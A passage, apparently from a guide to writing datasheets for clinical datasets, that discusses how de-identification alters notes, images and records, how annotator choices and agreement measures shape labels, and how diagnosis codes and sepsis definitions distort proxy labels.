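In free text, the dataset's maker can replace an identifier with a blank or a realistic substitute. MIMIC-IV replaces identifiers with three underscores, so a reader can see that something was removed but not whether it was a name, a place or a date.

*TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) illustrates substitution with a patient named John Smith, who has an appointment on 15 March 2023 and a follow-up call on 29 March. The software changes his name to Flynn Singleton and the dates to 25 March and 8 April, which preserves the 14-day gap. The substitutes have to be consistent, because a new random name at each mention would make it impossible to follow a patient or doctor from note to note. Consistent substitution can still merge different people under one name. In a test with 20,000 names, 3.3% of them collided in this way.

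Neither substitutes nor labelled placeholders such as "[PERSON]" are better for every task. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, compared them on 400 German cardiology letters. A model that sorts text into the sections of a letter scored 0.749 on the originals. Its score fell by 0.072 with substitutes and by 0.038 with placeholders. Removing more text made finding medications harder, with scores of 0.371 on the originals, 0.364 after cautious substitution (no detectable change) and 0.346 after aggressive substitution. The letters contained invented identifiers, and the test left dates unchanged, so these losses may not match those in a real release.

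The choice of substitute can matter more than the choice between substitutes and blanks. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a product made by their employer, Custodian Labs. When models sorted 250 Spanish case reports by type of diagnosis, no de-identification method changed accuracy by more than a point. But when the models had to work out the patient's age group, randomly drawn ages lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, blanking by 5 to 7, and the Custodian Labs product by at most 2.4. The product had replaced only 52% of the identifiers in these reports, so more thorough de-identification could lower accuracy further.

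### Clinical content lost by mistake

De-identification software also removes words that aren't identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined those words in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*. They ran several tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, after filling the blanks in both with invented identifiers. For three tools on each dataset, they drew 500 wrong removals at random. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated a change as serious if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

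The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of clinically relevant removals in the sample by the tool's total number of wrong removals, then dividing by the number of documents.

| Documents and tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | Serious, out of 500 | Wrong removals in total | Clinical words lost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 | 18,485 | about 4 |
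| Letters: ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 29,609 | about 4 |
| Letters: Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2,404 | about 2 |
| Summaries: Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 31,381 | about 14 |
| Summaries: ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 16,532 | about 4 |
| Summaries: Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 50,158 | about 13 |

Aghakasiri and colleagues write that 70–80% of wrong removals caused serious changes. By their counts, this is roughly true only of the clinically relevant removals, where the share is 68% to 87%. Across all wrong removals, it ranges from 2% to 77%. The low figures come from the letters, where many wrong removals were details of clinics and doctors, which the study didn't count as identifiers.

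The per-document estimates also change the ranking. On the letters, Llama 3.3 had the highest share of clinically relevant errors, but it made so few errors overall that it probably destroyed the least clinical content. A datasheet that reports only the share or only the per-document estimate could mislead readers.

*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports more reassuring results. Nearly every tool scored 0.98 or 0.99 on an automatic measure of how many sentences keep their clinical meaning, and Presidio scored 0.89. But in the first study's development tests, the same measure missed between 14% and 46% of the changes that human reviewers found, so the true scores may be lower.

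When software substitutes fictional details for real ones, wrongly altered clinical terms are harder to notice. In *Morpheus*, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) tested their own software on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes and found that it altered 190 of 6,747 clinical terms, or 2.8%. Three-quarters of these were drug names or eponyms (terms named after people, such as Parkinson's disease), which look like surnames. The software replaced them with fictional names of people, places or streets. It never replaced one drug with another, but the text doesn't mark the replacements, so a reader may see the name of a disease that doesn't exist.

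### Headers and faces in images

A medical image in DICOM, the standard file format, has a header with fields for the patient, the scanner and the time of the scan. Some analyses need those fields. In a PET scan, software compares the times of the tracer injection and the scan to calculate how much tracer the tissue took up. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) therefore warns against changing times in ways that disrupt such calculations. If the dates have been modified, the standard also requires a flag in the header and a description of the method in a separate document.

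Rules for de-identifying image headers can limit the research a collection is meant to support. Under the Radiological Society of North America's *Covid 19 Deidentification Protocol*, software shifts each patient's dates by up to 364 days. This preserves the time between a patient's scans, but researchers can't reliably assign a scan to a particular wave of the pandemic. The protocol also removes structured reports and most descriptive header fields.

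Software can reconstruct a patient's face from a head scan. Dataset makers can delete or blur the face ("defacing"), but this rules out research on whatever they removed, such as the eyes, sinuses or jaw. Defacing can also affect brain measurements if the software cuts too deep or if a later program uses the outline of the head to align scans. Makers can run the same measurements before and after defacing and publish the differences.

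### Blanks that de-identification made

The generic datasheet is a poor source of information about what de-identification changed. Its question on missing information excludes deliberate removals, so a dataset's maker can answer it fully without listing the fields that de-identification emptied. The maker could list them under the preprocessing questions, but those questions don't require it.

MIMIC-IV shows why a list matters. Johnson and colleagues delete every date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge, so an empty field doesn't mean that the patient is still alive. The rule also distorts longer follow-up. If two patients leave the hospital in 2150 and die in 2153, but only one has another hospital stay within a year of dying, the data include only that patient's date of death. Anyone who calculated three-year survival from these dates would miss deaths mainly among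 patients who never came back.

Laboratory results had a similar problem. According to the release notes from Johnson and colleagues, many values in an early version were missing only because de-identification had removed them, and a later version restored them. Until then, a user could easily have attributed the missing values to the laboratory.

### Lines for the datasheet

For each change, a datasheet should state what the maker altered, by what rule, and which analyses that rules out. The rule needs numbers. The range that Posada and colleagues give for SHIELD, 3 to 90 days per patient, is enough for a reader who knows the Paris results to see that weekly flu counts from those notes would be unreliable. Most users won't make that connection themselves, so the maker should spell it out. An invented example:

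| What we altered | Rule | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | One random offset per patient, in whole weeks, up to 26 weeks either way | Seasonal trends, the order of cases in an outbreak, crowding on a given day. Weekday effects survive. |
| Ages | 90 at every stay for anyone aged 90 or over | Comparisons among patients aged 90 or over |
| Deaths | Empty if more than a year after the last discharge | Survival beyond one year |
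| Notes | Consistent substitutes for names and places. In 200 checked notes, the software also replaced 31 clinical terms. | Research on places; counts of eponymous diseases without a manual check |
| Head scans | Face removed, with the program and version named in the header | Measurements of the eyes, sinuses and jaw |

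## Who decided each label, and how were disagreements settled?

An X-ray file doesn't include a diagnosis such as pneumonia, so somebody has to supply the label. Some dataset makers take it from a billing code or an existing report, which creates other problems. Others have doctors or other trained readers label each case. The generic datasheet has no question about how many people read each case or what happened when they disagreed.

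Those details matter because individual labellers differ widely. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 written cases into three classes of risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If one of them had labelled a dataset alone, a user could not have told from the file whether the labels were nearly perfect or close to random.

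### Choices that shape a label

The first choice is how many people read each case. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging software. One person labelled the images in 29 of them, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. The makers of the other 54 didn't specify a number. Most described the readers' profession, but many said no more about experience than "trained graders". Reporting was better among the 28 datasets of cervical cell images reviewed in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, of which 27 gave the readers' qualifications and 21 gave their number.

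Readers on one project can also have very different training. The five readers for *GS-BrainText* (2026), a set of brain-scan reports from Scotland, included a consultant neurologist and a medical student, and they trained together on 115 reports. When more than one person labelled a report, the team chose the final version based on "annotator expertise and consistency". A user can't reapply that rule without knowing who read which report.

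The information readers are given limits what they can decide. A dermatologist in a clinic can touch a lesion and ask how long it has been there, but a reader labelling a photograph can't. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), specialists looked for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in flat photographs that don't show swelling well. They used hard exudates, which are yellowish deposits, as a substitute. The definition of the label differed between sets of images. Deposits counted if they were within two optic disc diameters of the centre of the retina in the images used to tune the model, but within one in the test images.

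### How the rule can change the label

Krause and colleagues describe three common ways to settle disagreements: taking the majority answer, letting a senior reader decide, or having the readers discuss the case until they all agree.

Suppose three doctors read a chest X-ray that shows a faint patch behind the heart. Dr Adams and Dr Brown answer "no pneumonia". Dr Chen, the most senior, answers "pneumonia".

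| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No pneumonia |
| Dr Chen reads every image and has the last word | Pneumonia |
| Dr Chen reads an image only if the other two disagree | No pneumonia, because she never sees it |
| Discussion until all agree | Pneumonia if Dr Chen persuades the others, otherwise no pneumonia |

A datasheet could describe both the second and third rows as "a senior radiologist resolved disagreements", so it has to specify when that radiologist steps in.

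### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. But readers who guessed would also agree on some cases, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two readers label 100 images:

| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 20 | 10 |
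| Reader A: no pneumonia | 10 | 60 |

The two readers agree on 80 of the 100 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader answers "pneumonia" for 30 images and "no pneumonia" for 70. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have said "pneumonia" for 9% of images (0.30 × 0.30) and "no pneumonia" for 49% (0.70 × 0.70). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.58.

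kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The readers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Medical studies also commonly use two variants of kappa, weighted kappa for ordered grades, which penalises large differences more than small ones, and Fleiss' kappa for more than two readers.

Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts checked 51 statements that language models had extracted from research on cancer immunotherapy. They agreed on 92% of them, but kappa was only 0.29, because both experts accepted nearly every statement and would have agreed on about 89% by chance. In an earlier round, before they had written rules, they agreed on 55% and kappa was 0.05. A datasheet that gives the full table of counts lets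 readers see whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from one answer being rare.

Kappa also requires the readings from before any discussion, so nobody can calculate it later if the dataset keeps only the labels agreed on in discussion. *S-Chain* (2025), a set of labelled brain images, discarded annotations on which its three doctors did not reach consensus and then reported "100% inter-annotator agreement" for the rest, a figure any dataset would reach that way. The two specialists in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recorded their answers before discussing them. They agreed on 193 of 200 cases, with a kappa of 0.96, and then settled the other seven by discussion.

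### Readers can agree and be wrong

Agreement figures cannot reveal a mistake that all the annotators make, such as when two readers overlook the same faint patch. The annotators at Texas Children's Hospital made this kind of mistake when they left local place names unmarked.

Krause and colleagues measured how much disease a majority vote can miss. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every photograph on which they had differed until they agreed. Their majority grades from the first round matched the final grades closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. But of the 210 photographs with a final grade of moderate or worse, the majority had first graded only 185 (88.1%) as moderate or worse. They had graded 22 of the other 25 as showing no disease.

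Many of the errors were simple. When Krause and colleagues compared the final grades with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, they found 193 differences. In 69 of them, someone had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 were disagreements about whether a spot was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Discussion works well for mistakes like these because one reader can point to the spot.

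The choice of reference also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues compared an older and a newer model by AUC, where 1 is a perfect score. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when measured against the majority vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the grades settled by discussion, so the improvement looked about 30% larger with the second reference.

These results don't establish that the grades reached by discussion were right. The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, and a persuasive colleague can talk others into a mistake. Having a second panel discuss the same photographs would have been a useful check. The specialists also had to sharpen the grade definitions as they talked, and each said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice. A model that matches these labels may therefore grade differently from an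 ordinary clinic, even when neither has missed anything.

### When experts have different standards

Annotators sometimes disagree even when none of them has overlooked anything. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 snapshots of patient data from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383. One consultant put 2 of the 60 snapshots in the middle category, and another put 22 there.

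Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from another intensive-care dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. A hospital that used one of these models would in effect adopt one consultant's standards.

A majority vote of all 11 consultants did not solve the problem, as the model trained on those labels scored 0.254 out of 1 on the outside data. When Sylolypavan and colleagues counted only the votes of consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking this "learnability" before taking a vote. But ratings can be easy to reproduce without being sound. For example, a consultant who rated every patient C would easily pass the check. The outside test also didn't quite match what the consultants had rated. They had judged how ill patients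 were at that moment, but the test counted A as correct for patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and E for those who died within it.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also question the idea of a "super expert" whose opinion should settle disputes. They could not test this directly because the ratings were anonymous and they didn't know which consultants were senior. They relied instead on a moderate correlation (0.51) between how well a model reproduced its own consultant's ratings and how well it did on the outside data, which is weak evidence about seniority. Recording a rough band of experience with each consultant's code would have allowed a direct test.

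In other cases, the image doesn't contain the answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish this inherent uncertainty from annotation uncertainty, which better training or more readers can reduce. They studied photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each listed possible diagnoses in order. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports that the test set has 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions.

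For one lesion, five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as a possible diagnosis, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. The usual method of combining such ranked lists gives a first choice 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3. If tied diagnoses each receive the full points for their rank, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma gets 3.33. The final label is then "haemangioma", and a model that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong.

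Stutz and colleagues replaced the single winning label with a statistical model that generates many plausible sets of labels from the same lists. For at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis varied across these sets. One classifier's measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set used, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the readers are, which Stutz and colleagues had to assume because they could not measure it.

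### Language models as labellers

Some dataset makers have a language model draft the labels and ask doctors to correct them. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used language models to extract findings from the written reports on 1,000 chest X-rays. Three chest radiologists from a group of 17 then reviewed each image and its suggested labels without seeing the report. For 619 images, at least two of the three did not fully accept the suggestions.

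The radiologists were clearly willing to reject suggestions. But nobody labelled the images without seeing them first, so the study can't measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion. All 200 images in the final benchmark come from the 381 for which at least two radiologists accepted every suggestion. The benchmark's labels are therefore the language model's lists, and it excludes the most disputed images.

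Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622, which they describe as "substantial" agreement. On the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use, the same number is "moderate". It is also inflated, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote. Three readers who chose labels by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. Comparing pairs of readers would avoid this problem.

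Suggested labels can pull annotators towards them, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this effect in online crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous text, but leaves open whether experts are less susceptible. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected a language model's summaries of pathology reports, and agreement between them (kappa) was 0.844. When they labelled 196 of the cases again without the summaries, kappa changed by only 0.015 on average. This is evidence against strong anchoring, though the pathologists had seen the cases before. Kappa could also stay the same if the summaries had shifted both pathologists' answers, so comparing each pathologist's own labels with and without the summaries would be more informative.

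Other researchers use language models in place of a human reader. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a language model, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers to patients' questions. The model agreed with the senior doctor more closely than the trainee did on accuracy (kappa 0.788 against 0.664) but less closely on completeness (0.436 against 0.572), a difference that would not be visible in a single overall figure.

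Average agreement can also hide poor performance on hard cases. *MedKIT* (2026) compared two clinicians' scores for 100 model responses with those of several language-model judges. The judges' scores differed most from the clinicians' average where the clinicians disagreed with each other, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.60 on two tasks. A maker who replaces readers with a model should therefore report the model's agreement separately for disputed and undisputed cases.

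Language models can also help find errors in existing labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), researchers used them to recheck MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculation, and asked physicians to settle disagreements. On the 887 questions with revised labels, answers from four recent models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels, and the same answers scored substantially higher against the revised ones. Some of that gain could come from the tested models making the same mistakes as the models used for relabelling. The researchers guarded against this with 50 answers that physicians had calculated themselves.

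One cautious approach is to let models flag cases and have people decide them. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a language model and human annotators flagged possible errors in medical text, and medical experts and fact-checkers then judged them. Another is to store model and human labels separately. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used only physicians' ratings and consensus labels as the reference, and kept the language models' ratings as data to test against it.

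### One final label or every reading?

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of text labelling outside medicine, reports that dataset makers have traditionally published one label per case and treated disagreement as noise. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) want makers to release every reader's answer, or at least the fraction who said "yes", because a majority vote treats an image that 6 of 10 experts called positive the same as one that all 10 called positive.

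Lionetti and colleagues tested whether this matters by scoring four image models twice, once against majority labels and once against the fractions. For enlarged hearts in CheXpert, EfficientNet had the highest average precision under majority labels, with 0.531 against 0.493 for VGG-16, an older model. Under the fractions, VGG-16 came first with 0.491 against 0.480. The second gap is small, and a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one. But when they redrew the readers' answers at random many times, scoring by fractions gave significantly steadier rankings in eight of nine tasks by average precision, and in three of nine by AUC.

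A more practical reason to keep individual readings is that users can't recover them from a merged file. SCIN, a public set of skin photographs, combines the dermatologists' diagnoses for each case in one list without marking who gave which. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, needed to compare each dermatologist with the other two, so they tried to separate the lists by looking for jumps in the confidence ratings. This worked for only 78 of 318 cases, and those 78 were harder than the rest. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used another skin dataset that had no individual readings, so it simulated nine dermatologists per image. The simulation made all images with the same diagnosis equally ambiguous, which real images are not.

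A single label is also useful because a doctor must decide whether to treat the patient, and because many disagreements result from mistakes. If two of three readers miss a microaneurysm, a label of "one-third diseased" preserves their error, while discussion can correct it. The fraction of readers who see disease can also differ from the probability that the patient has it. *The problem with the 'truth'* proposes labels for endometriosis that reflect how radiologists' opinions are distributed, but if all three radiologists miss the disease, such a label would wrongly rule it out. With three readers, the fraction can take only four values, so it is a crude measure of doubt.

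Privacy is a lesser obstacle. Lionetti and colleagues consider the risk low if dataset makers replace readers' names with random codes, since most readers are professionals who have consented. The codes give less protection when a paper names a small team and lists each member's years of experience. Reporting experience in broad bands, such as "over 10 years", would reduce that risk.

Publishing both the final label and the first readings meets most of these concerns. Users who need one answer have it, and others can apply a different rule or study the disputed cases. *CytoCrowd* (2026), a set of 446 cell images, includes 14,579 markings by four pathologists along with the 6,402 objects in the final version, which senior pathologists verified. The supplement to *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) gives three readers' grades and the consensus grade for each image.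 Publishing both takes little extra work if a dataset's makers plan for it, but they have to save the first readings before anyone corrects them. For *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a set of liver scans, validators could return a disputed case to the original reader for changes. A process like that leaves no record of the disagreement unless the makers keep the earlier version.

### What to record about labels

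For labels that people made, a datasheet should cover the readers, what they saw, the definition they used, the rule for disputes and the agreement before any discussion. If a language model took part, the datasheet should name the version and include the prompt. An invented entry for 2,000 chest X-rays:

- Readers: Two radiologists, each with over 5 years' experience, read every image. A third, with over 20 years in chest imaging, read the images on which they disagreed.
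- Information shown: The image and the patient's age and sex. The readers did not see the original report, any suggested label or each other's answers.
- Definition: "Pneumonia" means a new opacity that the reader considers more likely to be infection than anything else. The full instructions are in the release.
- First readings: Both positive on 310 images, both negative on 1,530. Only the first reader was positive on 90, and only the second on 70. Cohen's kappa was 0.75.
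- Disputes: The third radiologist's answer was final for all 160 disputed images, and it was "pneumonia" for 95 of them.
- Check for shared errors: The third radiologist also read 200 randomly chosen images on which the first two had agreed, and gave a different answer for 9. We did not change those labels.
- Language models: None.
- Released: The final label and every reading, with a random code for each reader.

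## What do labels taken from diagnosis codes and reports measure?

Having doctors label every case is too slow and expensive for most large clinical datasets, so dataset creators often compute labels from hospital records made for another purpose, such as diagnosis codes or radiologists' reports. These proxy labels depend on the patient's illness, whether and how a doctor described it in writing, and how a coder or program interpreted that description.

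### From the doctor's note to the bill

Coders in American hospitals follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) when they turn a doctor's notes into billing codes. CMS and NCHS, the federal agencies responsible for public health insurance and health statistics, issue the guidelines.

Coding can leave out a disease that the patient has. Beyond the main diagnosis, coders report only conditions that affected the stay, for instance because they needed treatment or kept the patient in longer. They can't code an abnormal test result unless a doctor has noted that it matters. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, doubles after an operation. If no doctor writes "kidney injury", the bill won't include it. The coder can ask the doctor about the result only if the doctor followed it up with tests or treatment.

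A diagnosis code can also name a disease the patient never had. If the final diagnosis after a hospital stay is "probable", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", the coder must treat it as established. For outpatient visits, the coder must record the symptom instead. "Possible pneumonia" is therefore coded as pneumonia after a hospital stay, but as a symptom such as cough after a clinic visit. In a dataset that pools the two, a pneumonia code from a hospital stay can mean suspected or confirmed pneumonia, while one from a clinic visit should mean only confirmed pneumonia.

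Coders sometimes record a disease under another name. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. According to *Sepsis in silico*, coders may miss it when the doctor writes "SIRS", an older term for signs of widespread inflammation, or mentions only the infection. The bill then lists pneumonia or a urinary infection instead.

A diagnosis code records a decision that somebody made for payment or statistics. A patient without the code may be healthy, or may have a disease that nobody tested for, wrote down or needed to treat during that stay.

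### Sensitivity and predictive value

Recall and precision, which medical researchers call sensitivity and positive predictive value, describe most of the ways a proxy label can be wrong. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who have the label, and positive predictive value is the share of patients with the label who have the disease. Positive predictive value depends partly on specificity, the share of patients without the disease who lack the label.

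Take an invented dataset of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have pneumonia. The code has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the code | 325 | 95 | 420 |
| Lacks the code | 175 | 9,405 | 9,580 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The predictive value is 325 / 420, or about 77%, and 175 patients with pneumonia are labeled "healthy". If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had pneumonia, the same code would correctly label 65 and wrongly label 99 others, for a predictive value of about 40%. A predictive value measured in intensive care therefore doesn't apply to a clinic where the disease is rare.

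These errors also distort tests of a model. A perfect model would flag exactly the 500 patients with pneumonia, but scored against the codes, it would appear to raise 175 false alarms and miss 95 cases. A model that had also learned the coders' habits could score higher.

### How accurate real codes are

Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another source. Specificity was usually high, but the middle half of sensitivities ranged from 44% to 91%, and the middle half of predictive values from 59% to 91%. Cancer codes were more accurate than most, while the middle half of sensitivities for hormonal and metabolic diseases ranged from 18% to 94%. Accuracy varies so much that a dataset's maker can't assume an average applies to their own codes. All but two of the studies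 came from high-income countries, and Campbell and colleagues judged the reference standard to be at high risk of bias in 45% of them. More than half used patients' charts as the reference, which omit any disease that no doctor recorded.

Blood tests avoid that problem. *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* (Sato, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compared codes with creatinine results for 7,374 surgical patients at three Japanese hospitals. The tests identified acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 663 patients. Only 35 patients had the code, and 27 of those were among the 663. The predictive value was 77%, the same as in the invented case, but the sensitivity was 4%. A datasheet that reported only the predictive value would not show that the codes missed most cases.

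Most of the missed injuries were mild, and doctors might reasonably have thought they weren't worth recording. But even for moderate and severe injuries, the sensitivity was only 13%. Sato and colleagues suggest that many patients recovered before the doctor wrote the discharge summary, and that specialists in other fields overlook kidney injury. They also point out that Japanese hospitals have no financial reason to record it as a complication, because payment depends on the main diagnosis.

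The omissions varied with the type of surgery. Kidney injury was about three times as common after heart and blood-vessel surgery as after other surgery when identified by blood test (24% against 7%), but about 70 times as common when identified by code (4.4% against 0.06%). A model trained on these codes would mostly learn which surgical teams record kidney injury.

The best-known check of American data is an older one of MIMIC-III. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) used software to find disease names in the list of diagnoses in each discharge summary, then looked for a matching code. For each of the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences were potentially missing. High blood pressure, the most frequent, had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%.

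The true figure could be higher or lower than 35%. A qualified coder and a doctoral student checked a sample of the codes that the software flagged as missing and judged 88% of them to be correct. In some of the other cases, the original coder may have found a more specific diagnosis elsewhere in the notes. However, the software read only one section of each summary and looked for only 400 codes, so it would have missed many real omissions. Searle and colleagues also found more uncoded diagnoses in longer lists, which they attributed to time pressure on coders. But a longer list also contains more diagnoses to miss, so the link doesn't prove that coders are less careful with complex cases.

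### The break in October 2015

The American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015 raised the number of available diagnosis codes from about 14,600 to 71,500. Only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent. Researchers usually work with broader categories of codes, which were supposed to keep data from before and after the switch comparable.

The recorded prevalence of a diagnosis often changed when coding switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed insurance claims for more than 18 million people from 2010 to 2017. In two widely used sets of diagnostic categories, the prevalence of about one in six categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. In the set used for payments between health insurers, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%. ICD-10 has single codes that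 tie diabetes to another condition, such as low blood sugar, and the set counts these as complications. Under ICD-9, a coder would have entered the two conditions separately, without necessarily linking them.

Recorded heart attacks rose by 132% in the insurers' set and hardly changed in the other. The insurers' set had only just begun to count a common type, the non-ST-elevation heart attack, which the other had always included. The jump came from the grouping software, not from any change in patients or coders. Smaller breaks are common too. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites Medicare hospital data in which irregular heartbeats fell by 8.9% and psychoses rose by 10.9%.

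Any label built from records before and after October 2015 may contain such a step, and a model can learn it as if the disease had changed. The simplest check is to compare how common the label is under each version of the codes.

### One disease name, several groups of patients

Sepsis has no single blood test, so researchers define it by combinations of codes, test results and treatments. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored a commercial prediction model against each.

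| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The largest group of septic patients is about two and a half times the size of the smallest. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest for SEP-1. Its alerts were most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A developer could report whichever result looked best, and a reader told only that the label was "sepsis" could not tell which definition was used.

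Groups of patients defined by diagnosis codes alone may barely overlap, even when we would expect one to contain the other. In *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments*, one set of codes for sepsis identified 378 patients and another for severe sepsis identified 184, but only 55 patients were in both groups.

Widening the code list finds more sepsis but can still miss most cases. In Germany, *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* estimated 318 cases per 100,000 adults a year from codes that name sepsis, and 1,006 after adding every combination of an infection code with an organ-failure code. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* (Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues, 2023) compared both approaches with record review in southern Sweden, where the discharging doctor assigns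 the codes. Record review found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients, while codes that name sepsis found it in 1.0% and the wider list in 1.4%.

The narrowest Swedish list also selected sicker patients. Of the patients it identified, 29% died within 30 days, compared with 16% of those whose records met the clinical definition. A model trained on labels from that list would learn to recognise late or severe sepsis.

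Labels can differ even when they follow the same published definition. Sepsis-3 requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection, but doesn't fix the moment of onset. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compares three onset times in MIMIC-III: when the organs worsen, when doctors first suspect infection, or whichever comes first. The study excluded patients who were already septic within four hours of entering intensive care, so the choice of onset time also affected which patients remained. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178. Changing the onset time moved a model's AUC by up to 6 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 1 to 5. Much of the effect of onset time came from the exclusions, since the gaps shrank when the same strict exclusion rule applied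 to all three versions.

Gaps in the available data can also force researchers to define the same label differently. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* identified suspected infection from antibiotics and laboratory cultures in two intensive-care databases, but used infection codes in a third because its culture results were incomplete. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, concludes that code-based labels and Sepsis-3 labels are different prediction targets and not interchangeable.

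Users can't work out how a label was defined if the dataset no longer includes the fields behind it. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026), which presents a forecasting model, used a dataset derived from MIMIC-IV in which 553 of 6,882 stays had a positive sepsis label. The fields that would have shown evidence of infection were missing, so the paper rightly called the label "dataset-defined" and did not claim to predict Sepsis-3. The original query would have shown how the label was defined.

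### Labels read from radiology reports

Makers of X-ray collections often take labels from the radiologist's written report. In the simplest method, a program searches the report for words associated with each finding, then checks for negation so that "no evidence of pneumothorax" doesn't count as a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung).

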